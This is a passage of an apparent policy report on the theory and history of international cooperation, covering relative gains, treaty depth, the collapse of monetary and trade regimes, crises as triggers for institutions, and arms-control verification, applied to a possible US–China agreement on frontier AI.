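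One remedy is to keep outsiders from the benefits. Keohane notes that many regimes do this. Only members can borrow from the International Monetary Fund or claim oil from the International Energy Agency's emergency scheme. Outsiders can't be kept from enjoying some goods, such as a stable climate, so members need some other penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, since a state can avoid punishment for breaking a promise by not making one. Trade restrictions could enforce both, but severe ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. Barrett prefers to split the problem into separate but linked agreements, such as one for each greenhouse gas.

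### Do institutions matter, or only power?

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argues from realism, the school that explains world politics by states' pursuit of power and security. In his view, institutions reflect the distribution of power. Great powers design them to serve their own interests and follow the rules as long as the rules match those interests, so the institutions themselves explain very little of how states behave.

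Keohane and Martin (1995) reply that major states have spent heavily on expanding institutions, which is strange if institutions don't matter. Mearsheimer argues that this happened because American policymakers dislike realism and have embraced a more agreeable theory. Ruggie (1995) answers that American officials after 1945 had definite institutional aims in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them against constant opposition from realists at home.

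Both replies are good evidence that leaders thought institutions were useful, but not that the leaders were right. A better test is what happens when power shifts and the rules stay the same. Keohane's evidence on this is mixed. In 1971 the United States abandoned the Bretton Woods monetary rules that it had largely written, as Mearsheimer would expect. But for some years before that, it had followed them to its own disadvantage. The trade rules weakened in the 1970s as American dominance declined, but trade among industrial countries kept growing in most years, and governments that wanted trade protection tended to look for loopholes rather than break the rules openly. Institutions seem to have slowed the effects of shifting power without stopping them. This evidence comes mostly from economic relations among American allies, several of which relied on the United States for military protection,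 so it is a much weaker guide to what rivals will do when their security is at stake.

Security is the subject of the other main realist objection. A state may turn down an agreement that benefits it if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could use the difference against it later. Such relative gains are, according to Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, what Keohane and other institutionalists leave out. They worry about cheating, but an agreement that everyone keeps can still leave one side weaker. Grieco expresses a state's satisfaction as

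U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose an agreement gives one state 10 and its partner 14. The first state accepts if k is below 2.5 and refuses if it is above. Grieco expects k to be low between old allies and high between enemies, or where the gains convert easily into military strength.

Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains becomes less of an obstacle to cooperation as the number of states grows. If there are only two states and each cares only about how it does compared with the other, neither has a reason to sign an agreement that gives both 10, because neither gains on the other. If there are ten states and each compares itself with the average of the others, two that make the same agreement each gain 10, while the other nine, including the partner, gain 1.1 on average. Each of the two therefore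 comes out 8.9 ahead. Even an unequal agreement is attractive, because a state that gets 10 while its partner gets 14 is still 8.4 ahead of the average. A state that refused to cooperate would only leave the gains to states that did.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument. Suppose one state gets 10 from an agreement and its partner gets 14. If the first state compares itself only with its partner, it falls 4 behind, however many other countries there are. Snidal's result therefore gives much more reason to expect cooperation among many roughly equal powers than between two great rivals. Snidal accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors. Side-payments can help, since each state gets 12 if the partner hands over 2. But the two sides must agree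 on how large the gap is, which is difficult when the gains are strategic.

### Shallow promises and long negotiations

States keep most of their treaties. The lawyer Louis Henkin, quoted by Keohane, wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. Some scholars concluded from such findings that enforcement hardly matters and that most violations come from confusion or a lack of means, which advice and assistance can fix.

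Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. States choose what to promise, and they often promise little more than they would have done without a treaty. If several countries that each catch 90,000 tonnes of fish a year agree to a limit of 100,000 tonnes each, all of them can comply without reducing their catch. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties usually bring larger gains, but they also increase the temptation to cheat, and with it the need for enforcement. The compliance record of shallow treaties is thus a poor guide to whether states would keep deep ones. States may also never sign a deep treaty that they doubt they could enforce, and compliance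 records leave out such cases.

A perfect compliance record could mean that an institution works very well or that it requires no change in its members' behaviour. Telling the two apart means estimating what the members would have done on their own, which is usually a matter of judgement.

The repeated game also takes the terms of the agreement as given. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that there are almost always many possible versions of a treaty, and that states disagree about which is best. He objects to the way Martin and others sort issues into coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas, because on nearly every issue states must first bargain over the terms and then enforce them.

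States that care about the future are more likely to keep an agreement, but they also have more reason to hold out for a good one, because they will live with its terms for longer. For example, suppose one version of a treaty gives the first state 6 a round and the second state 4, another version reverses the numbers, and both states get nothing until they agree. Accepting the worse version today is worth 4/(1−d), where d is how much a state values a payoff next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. Getting the better version after n rounds of waiting is worth d^n × 6/(1−d). A state therefore does better by waiting if the other side gives in after n rounds and d^n is above two-thirds.

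| Discount factor (d) | Longest wait worth making for the better terms |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.9 | 3 rounds |
| 0.99 | 40 rounds |

If both sides reason like this, they can remain deadlocked for years over a treaty that each would prefer to none. Uncertainty makes this worse, since neither knows the least the other would accept and both have a reason to bluff. Fearon thinks this bargaining problem explains some costly standoffs in trade and arms negotiations, including the early Cold War arms competition, better than fear of cheating does. It also qualifies Keohane's case for institutions, because a regime that everyone expects to last gives its members more reason both to comply and to fight over the rules at the beginning.

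### Conditions for stable cooperation

These arguments differ on how often rivals will cooperate but are largely compatible on what makes cooperation last. Cooperation is most likely under the following conditions.

1. The leaders of each essential state believe that mutual restraint is better for them than mutual cheating (R is greater than P).
2. They expect to go on dealing with each other and care about the results, so that d is high and no final round is in sight.
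3. A single round of cheating brings a limited advantage, and the victim can survive it and respond.
4. The others detect cheating and react quickly enough that d^L stays at or above (T−R)/(T−P).
5. The states that would have to punish a cheat can identify it, and would rather punish it than forgive it.
6. A group small enough to monitor its own members gains by acting even if everyone else stays out, and it includes the states whose absence would defeat the purpose.
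7. No essential state expects its main rival to gain so much more that the difference threatens its security, or else the rival can compensate it.
8. Delay costs enough that states settle on one version of the agreement instead of holding out for better terms.
9. The agreement requires members to do something they would not have done anyway. A shallow agreement can be perfectly stable without this, but it changes nothing.

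## What does the history of globalisation show about how institutions break down?

Since 1870 governments have run the world economy under common rules in four main periods, and each time the rules broke down at least in part. The rules covered money and trade, where the stakes are usually lower than in a contest over frontier AI. But they lasted for decades among states of very unequal power, so they give some evidence about what fails first.

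### The gold standard, 1870 to 1914

Before the First World War, most large economies were on the gold standard. Each government fixed the price of its currency in gold and promised to exchange it for gold at that price, which also fixed exchange rates. No treaty required this, and no organisation supervised it. Countries joined one by one, largely because their lenders and trading partners already had. A country that spent more abroad than it earned lost gold, and its central bank then raised interest rates to attract gold back, even if this raised unemployment at home.

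*The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) cites an estimate that the system's stable exchange rates produced perhaps 20% of the growth in world trade between 1880 and 1910. Tariffs and other barriers changed little over the period.

*Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen, 1987) credits a group of European countries with holding the gold standard together, more than Britain, the dominant financial power to which economists often give the credit. It also finds that these countries benefited at the expense of poorer ones. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, gold flowed to London. Central banks on the Continent raised their own rates to protect their reserves, so the money came from Latin America and other regions that could not stop the outflow. Most of the currencies threatened in a crisis belonged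 to these regions.

This system ended because of war, not because of a dispute about its rules. All the main belligerents except the United States restricted the movement of gold and loosened the link between their currencies and gold.

### The interwar collapse

Most countries had returned to the gold standard by 1928. Unlike in the earlier period, there was also a general-purpose international organisation, the League of Nations, founded in 1920, though the United States never joined. The League had a council, a permanent staff and committees on finance, trade and health, and in 1927 it held a conference on lowering trade barriers.

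The restored gold standard was weaker than the old one. Most governments returned to roughly their pre-war exchange rates, although the war had changed what rates their economies could support. The United States and France held about 60% of the gold. Wider voting rights and stronger trade unions also gave investors new reasons to doubt that central banks would defend the gold standard at the expense of jobs.

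Central banks then competed for gold by raising interest rates. As Keynes pointed out, a high rate attracted gold only if it was higher than everyone else's, so when all of them raised rates nobody gained and every economy slowed. France's share of the world's gold reserves did rise for a time, from 13% in 1928 to 28% in 1932, when it and the United States together held nearly 63%.

The Smoot-Hawley tariff, which the United States enacted in June 1930, seems to have contributed less to the collapse of trade than popular accounts often suggest. It raised the average duty on taxable imports from 40% to 47%, but only 6% of Europe's exports had gone to the United States in 1928. Canada and a few European countries retaliated, though Eichengreen and Irwin find that relatively few countries raised tariffs over the following year.

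The monetary rules broke down first, and the trade rules followed. In the summer of 1931 Austria's largest bank failed, and investors rushed to get their money out of Germany. Germany responded with strict controls on foreign exchange, so British banks could no longer recover their loans there, and in September Britain left the gold standard. The pound fell, British goods became cheaper, and other countries responded with trade barriers. Over the next sixteen months 23 countries raised tariffs across the board and 32 imposed quotas, licences or bans on imports. The volume of world trade fell by a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and trade barriers account for a little less than half of the fall.

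Delegates from more than sixty countries met in London in June 1933 to stabilise currencies and lower tariffs. President Roosevelt, who had just taken the dollar off gold and wanted American prices to rise, rejected the currency plan, and the conference broke up in July without an agreement. Eichengreen and Irwin think the best response to the slump would have been for all countries to loosen monetary policy together. Governments couldn't agree to this because they blamed the slump on different causes, and because some countries, especially Germany, had recently suffered ruinous inflation. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal from the League of Nations that same year.

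### Bretton Woods, 1944 to 1971

The next system had a clear leader, the United States. Forty-four countries met at Bretton Woods in 1944 and adopted a largely American design. Other currencies had a fixed value in dollars, and foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold at $35 an ounce. A new organisation, the International Monetary Fund, lent to countries that ran short of foreign currency.

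The United States could easily keep its promise at first. After the war it held 60% of the world's gold, worth six times as much as the dollars that foreign governments held in 1949. It also supplied other countries with dollars, including $11.6 billion in Marshall Plan grants between 1948 and 1952.

This generosity also weakened the system. As trade grew, governments needed larger reserves, and dollars made up about half of the increase up to 1958. Every dollar that went abroad was another claim on the US gold stock. From 1965 foreign governments' claims exceeded that stock, so the United States could no longer have honoured them all at once. Eichengreen concludes that a leader that stabilises the system tends to use up its ability to keep doing so.

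Several governments joined the United States in a gold pool that sold gold to hold down the price. In the four months after Britain devalued the pound in November 1967, the pool sold $3 billion of gold, of which the United States supplied $2.2 billion. Its partners supplied the rest, even though they could have expected to profit from buying gold instead. American pressure was probably part of the reason, but Eichengreen thinks they also wanted to save the Bretton Woods system.

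In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating. The first Bretton Woods rule to fail was therefore an obligation of the United States, which led the system.

### The World Trade Organization and the American withdrawals

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with something close to a court. A member that thinks another has broken the trade rules can ask for a panel of experts to judge the case. Either side can appeal to a standing Appellate Body, and if the loser doesn't comply, the winner may retaliate with tariffs. But every member must consent to new appointments to the Appellate Body. The United States has withheld its consent under presidents of both parties, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear a case.

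A state that loses a WTO dispute can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. A WTO official quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counted 25 of these appeals "into the void". The United States complains that the judges created obligations that members had never accepted, and US officials list 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

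WTO members have brought about two-thirds fewer cases a year since the system's paralysis began. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning, and The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began, or about eight a year. The WTO numbers its cases in order, and Brazil's latest is number 646, so members must have brought around 590 in the first 25 years, or nearly 24 a year. Governments may have other reasons to bring fewer cases, but the size of the fall suggests that many no longer think it worth the trouble.

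Brazil's case against American duties that total 37.5% on some of its goods shows what is left of the WTO's dispute system. The United States blocked Brazil's request for a panel in November, but as Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains, a defendant can do this only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again in December. If Brazil then wins, the United States can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The WTO could not stop the sweeping tariffs that President Trump had imposed without Congress, but the same article notes that the US Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026.

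The WTO has also largely lost the ability to make new rules. Its members have formally discussed reform since 2022 without narrowing their differences, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), and their ministers made no meaningful progress on it in Yaoundé in March 2026. A ban on customs duties for software, films and other electronic transmissions, in place since 1998, lapsed the same month. Okonjo-Iweala says in the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) that members have not yet resumed substantive negotiations in any area. Ministers next meet in 2028.

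Trade itself is more open than this suggests. WAM's *New trade-restrictive measures surge but WTO members step up trade facilitation efforts* (2026) reports WTO figures showing that import restrictions introduced since 2009 covered a record 21.3% of world imports in mid-2026. But in the first half of that year, WTO members introduced 466 measures that made trade easier and 333 that made it harder. Many of the measures that eased trade were temporary responses to disruption in the Strait of Hormuz.

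The United States has also left many other bodies altogether. *U.S. will exit dozens of international organizations* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 organisations in January 2026, after earlier exits from the World Health Organization and UNESCO. One of the 66 is the United Nations climate convention of 1992, to which every other country belongs. In September the United States also left a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (ABC News, 2026).

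### Which explanation fits?

Kindleberger blames the interwar collapse on the lack of a leading country. Eichengreen puts more weight on governments' failure to cooperate and on the gold standard, which prevented them from fighting unemployment. Others point to a domestic backlash against open markets, or to shifts in power that left the rules out of date.

These accounts overlap, but the 1930s can be used to partly test them because countries left the gold standard at different times. Eichengreen and Irwin find that trade barriers rose more in countries that stayed on gold. If protectionist lobbies had simply taken over during the slump, barriers should have risen about equally in both groups. Between 1928 and 1935, average tariffs rose in every member of the gold bloc (Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland) but barely changed in most countries that had followed Britain off gold.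 Among eight countries compared in 1937, the four from the gold bloc also applied quotas to more of their imports. After the bloc devalued in 1936, France cut its tariffs by 15% to 20% within a month.

Britain does not fit the gold explanation neatly. Leaving gold should have reduced its need for protection, but five months later it imposed a general tariff of 10%, mainly because the Conservatives, who had wanted a tariff for decades, had gained power during the crisis. Domestic politics therefore matters independently, as well as being part of the gold explanation. According to Schwartz's (1998) review of Eichengreen's later book *Globalizing Capital*, one of its main themes is that fixed exchange rates last when governments are insulated from domestic pressure. Following the rules required much the same sacrifice in 1930 as in 1900, but by 1930 more of the people who bore it could vote.

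The scramble for gold is the best evidence for Kindleberger's argument. Before 1914 the Bank of England was strong enough to anticipate how other central banks would react when it set its interest rate, and they adjusted to it. In the late 1920s London, Paris and New York worked against each other. Eichengreen accepts this point, but his model of two countries on a fixed exchange rate shows why a leader might still fail to keep order. Suppose a country that devalues takes 6 units of output from the other, and each devaluation causes 10 units of losses from disruption, which the two share in proportion to their size.

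| Relative size | Smaller or first country gains by devaluing, if unanswered | Other country loses if it does nothing | Other country loses if it devalues too | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1 | 11 | 10 | It would retaliate, so neither devalues |
| 20 and 80 | 4 | 14 | 16 | It would not retaliate, so the small country devalues |

A large country bears most of the disruption, so it has little reason to punish a small one. The model covers only two countries and one round, and leaves out other threats such as withdrawing military protection. But it suggests that a dominant state is better at keeping the rules itself than at making others keep them.

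Bretton Woods and the WTO don't fit Kindleberger's account well, since both had a leader when they broke down. A shift in power explains part of the Bretton Woods case. As Europe and Japan recovered, the American share of the world's gold shrank and the promise to exchange dollars for gold became harder to keep. But that promise would have become harder to keep even without a shift in power, though more slowly, because the system depended on American debts. The WTO is harder to judge because the American veto fits two explanations. The official one is that the United States objects to the judges' reasoning, and the power-shift one is that Washington no longer wants rules that also protect a rising China.

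Four episodes are too few, and differ in too many ways, to settle the argument. The gold constraint seems to best explain which countries closed their markets in the 1930s, and the lack of a leader explains the fight over gold. In 1971 and 2019, by contrast, the system depended on the continued consent of one state, which withdrew it. An AI agreement would probably depend on the consent of two states.

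### Did trade keep the peace?

Economic interdependence did not prevent the First World War. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914, and the writer Norman Angell had become famous for arguing that a war between such economies would ruin the winner too. He was largely right about the cost. The Second World War came after a decade in which trade had shrunk and split into blocs, so major wars have followed both high and low interdependence.

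Trade may still have made war less likely in each case, since nobody can count the wars it prevented. But it can also make war more likely when a state fears losing imports it can't replace. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan went to war partly to seize a supply of its own.

### What survived

Some trade rules have outlasted the support of the United States, which did most to create them. In 2020 a group including China, Brazil and the European Union set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, agreeing to take appeals to arbitration. It now has 61 of the WTO's 166 members and has resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Sixty members have also kept the ban on duties on electronic transmissions among themselves. These arrangements bind only those who join, and the United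 States has not joined the appeals scheme. They are evidence that middle powers and even China will maintain rules without American help, but not that such rules can restrain the United States.

Technical bodies have been more durable. The International Telecommunication Union was founded in 1865 as a telegraph union, because clerks had to write messages down at each border and hand them across. It survived both world wars. The International Civil Aviation Organization has set standards for air travel since the 1940s, and the Soviet Union joined in 1970, during the Cold War. The Basel Committee, where bank regulators agree on common standards, dates from 1974 and admitted China in 2009.

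Rivalry can even be a reason to stay in international bodies. American officials said in January 2026 that they would keep investing in standard-setting organisations where the United States competes with China, including those for telecommunications, shipping and labour, according to Novinite's *Trump Pulls US Out of 66 International Organizations*. States would be expected to behave this way in a coordination game, where a government that leaves lets its rival choose the standard. The precedent is encouraging for common AI testing standards, but it offers little evidence about limits on training.

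Giving an institution a narrow task may also help it survive. Clavin (2022), in *Turbulence and the Lessons of History*, notes that the League handled many subjects at once, while its successors after 1945 mostly had one each, such as health, food or finance. A quarrel over security is less likely to stop work on vaccines if separate organisations handle the two. The drawback, Clavin adds, is that shocks cross these boundaries. An AI accident could easily involve several organisations with nobody in charge.

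### Do crises create institutions?

The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the Bretton Woods system followed the Great Depression and the Second World War. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this pattern to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They think that US-Chinese competition makes binding AI rules close to impossible for now, and that lasting regimes more often come from systemic failure than from foresight. A serious AI crisis might therefore make an agreement possible, if governments have prepared one. The paper relies on three case studies and a brief account of Chernobyl.

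| Crisis | What followed internationally | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Binding conventions on nuclear safety | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Financial Stability Board; Basel III rules on banks' capital | Central banks, the G20, a weaker Financial Stability Forum |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Very little | National cyber agencies, but no international body with authority |
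| COVID-19, 2020 | A Pandemic Agreement with major gaps | World Health Organization, without enforcement powers |

The 2008 financial crisis is the strongest case. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, officials broadly understood how the trouble spread, and bodies with the necessary powers already existed. Basel III was a substantial commitment because it required banks to fund more of their business with their owners' money, which costs them profit. Regulators also began to score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and any bank above a set score automatically faces tighter supervision and higher capital requirements. An AI agreement could similarly impose extra duties above a set level of compute or capability.

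WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, before a researcher stopped it by registering a web address. It cost Britain's health service £92 million, and Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks. Chatham House counts this as a success and says the attack helped clarify which targets states consider off limits. But it concedes that the attack produced minimal international governance, the outcome that matters for the thesis.

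COVID-19 is a counterexample. Estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million, yet governments mostly acted alone, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The agreement they later adopted either leaves out issues such as fair access to vaccines and long-term funding or covers them only in non-binding terms. Chatham House presents the pandemic as a warning and attributes the failure to the dispute over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and a weak World Health Organization.

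In the paper's evidence, two of the four crises led to strong international rules. That figure means little, because Wilkinson and colleagues picked the cases for their variety and don't claim to have surveyed all crises. Their sample also can't show whether lasting regimes usually follow failures, because testing that would require starting from a list of regimes. If, for example, a hundred crises produce eight lasting regimes and states create two more in quiet times, then 80% of regimes follow a crisis, but the chance that a given crisis leads to one is only 8%. A government waiting for an AI disaster to bring rivals together needs to know how likely a crisis is to produce a lasting regime.

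Some lasting regimes, such as the telegraph union and the WTO, needed no disaster. The WTO came out of eight years of ordinary bargaining. Crises can also destroy cooperation, as the bank failures of 1931 did. That crisis is a useful check on the conditions listed in the Chatham House paper, since they were not drawn from it. Like the crisis of 2008, it hurt all the major economies, and central banks and the League were there to respond. A shared diagnosis, one of the paper's conditions, was most clearly missing. The comparison supports the list of conditions more than the general thesis.

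An AI crisis might well fail the same test. Engineers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, and a government whose company caused the damage would have reason to dispute the facts. The harm might fall mainly on one great power, or look like an attack by the other. The natural response would then be to build faster. The worst accidents that researchers fear, such as permanently losing control of a system, might leave nobody able to learn from them.

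What states are asked to agree on also matters. Within months of Chernobyl, they concluded two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them, but neither stopped anyone from building reactors. A comparable AI accident would make an incident hotline more likely, and perhaps common safety tests. It could lead to a limit on training only if it changed what leaders in both Washington and Beijing believe about the danger of racing.

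Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and setting up channels between experts. These precautions are sensible even if their thesis is too strong. In both successful cases, the organisations and much of the expertise existed before the crisis, and governments had only a short time to use them before attention moved on.

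## What have rivals' agreements on strategic technologies achieved?

Trade rules require governments to give up some income and some freedom. Agreements on strategic technologies can require them to give up weapons or whole industries and to let an opponent verify their compliance. Rivals have seldom accepted such terms. Four of the five cases below concern arms, and the fifth, the Montreal Protocol, concerns industrial chemicals.

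### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why rivals seldom agree to limit arms. A state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, but a visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles may also show how best to attack the base. Inspection must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

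In their model, one state may arm secretly while the other watches. In slightly simplified notation, the first state has no reason to cheat if

d[p + q(1−p)]S ≥ dpG − k

where

- p is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon
- q is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded
- G is what the weapon is worth to the cheat, compared with being caught
- k is the cost of a year's work
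- S is what the two states save between them by not arming
- d is the discount factor, as in the repeated game

S matters because it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance, and so the most it can take away. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating. Suppose d is 0.9, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a year's work has a 10% chance of success, the watching state must be able to detect 32% of violations. If the chance of success is 20%, with the other values unchanged, it must be able to detect 86%.

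Now suppose inspections able to catch more than 60% of violations would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. The two states can limit the slower programme with any inspections that catch between 32% and 60% of violations, but no level of inspection satisfies both sides for the faster one.

The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state caught cheating at once would be no better off than without an agreement, and an agreement saves both sides the cost of arming. In the appendix to Coe and Vaynman, the main results still hold when both states can arm.

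Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office had concealed the weapons programmes, but it was also responsible for Saddam's personal safety. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

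Few states face a rival trying to overthrow their leader, so Iraq alone would be weak support for a general theory. The treaties between the world wars are a better test because the same governments limited some weapons but not others.

### Battleships, 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in five navies. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five stopped building these ships for ten years, and they scrapped or cancelled dozens.

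Nobody inspected the shipyards, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Spies could not tell whether a ship was slightly over its permitted weight, but a small excess mattered little.

The great powers also discussed limiting aircraft and armies but reached no agreement on either. Such limits would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Allied supervisors in Germany after the First World War had managed to tell civil from military aviation, so governments knew that inspection could work. Britain still refused it, because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing this. Coe and Vaynman also find that the United States feared inspections would let Japan learn too much about American defences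 in the Philippines.

All five navies saved money. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, but Britain and the United States promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan dominant near home. American codebreakers knew from reading Japan's telegrams that it would settle for 60% of the American tonnage, so the bluffing that Fearon describes did not work. Competition moved to cruisers, which were too small to fall under the tonnage caps, until a further treaty in 1930 limited those as well.

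The limits held for over a decade, apart from some breaches. By 1934, Japanese officers who thought the ratio humiliating had won the debate over it in Japan. Japan gave notice that December that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The problem of inspection explains what the five powers were able to limit, but not why Japan left.

### Atomic energy, 1946

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining onward. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

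International ownership of uranium plants would have made checking simpler, because any plant owned by a country would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. But inspectors would still have had to search the Soviet Union, one of the most closed countries in the world, for secret plants.

Moscow wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first. It rejected the plan as an attempt to make the American monopoly permanent, according to *Правила Судного дня*, a history in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The objection had some merit, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its work and admit foreigners at the start, while the Americans would have kept their bombs for a time and their knowledge permanently. Delay also favoured Moscow, whose scientists were already working on a bomb and tested one in 1949. A more generous offer might well have failed too, because Stalin had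 no reason to accept inspection in return for equality if he could soon achieve equality without it.

### The spread of nuclear weapons, 1968

Five states had tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union wanted no more to do so. Cameron argues in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance as well as to stabilise relations with each other.

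The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is openly unequal. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours won't arm. Several, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American military protection.

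States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its inspectors check the declarations with measurements, cameras and seals. The agency aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of plutonium in readily usable form, roughly enough for one bomb, go missing.

One remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest for inspections that reveal too much is an outside inspector that reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides trust the inspector not to leak secrets or cover up cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency's task is also easier because it mostly visits civilian plants, which hold fewer military secrets. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

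President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, but nobody knows how much, because many members either never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's failures are clearer than its successes. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Iraq signed but hid much of a weapons programme until its defeat in 1991. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts, then reversed the decision. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that no other member has used the right to withdraw, and that many do not recognise North Korea's exit as valid. Sanctions followed, but North Korea kept its weapons.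 The other members knew that it had broken the treaty but were unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping it, which could have included a war next to Seoul.

### Missiles and warheads, 1972 to 2026

The superpowers began to limit their arsenals only when they could check on each other without on-site inspections. A 1951 CIA report had found that unrestricted inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos reliably, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded.

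The limits in SALT I closely matched what satellites could see. The agreement held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, and capped missile tubes on submarines. But it set no limit on warheads, according to the Arms Control Association, and both sides went on fitting several to each missile. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, this part of the deal was shallow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year was deeper, since it restricted each side to 200 interceptors, later 100. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the Nixon administration had several aims in negotiating it, including both stability and advantage over the Soviet Union.

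Satellites could not track the medium-range missiles of the 1980s, which were carried on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had exaggerated the risk of inspections. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

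| Agreement | Main limit on each side | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile silos and submarine tubes | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 200, later 100, missile interceptors | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 missiles and bombers | Never in force; US stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrew in 2019 |
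| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

New START took the INF approach further. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover as long as inspectors could still count them. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the treaty's warhead limit 74% below START I's, although the two treaties counted warheads somewhat differently.

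These nuclear arms agreements were easier to keep because the two sides were roughly equal, so neither had to accept permanent second place. Large arsenals also helped, because a few dozen hidden warheads change little when each side has thousands. The same number would be decisive in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons.

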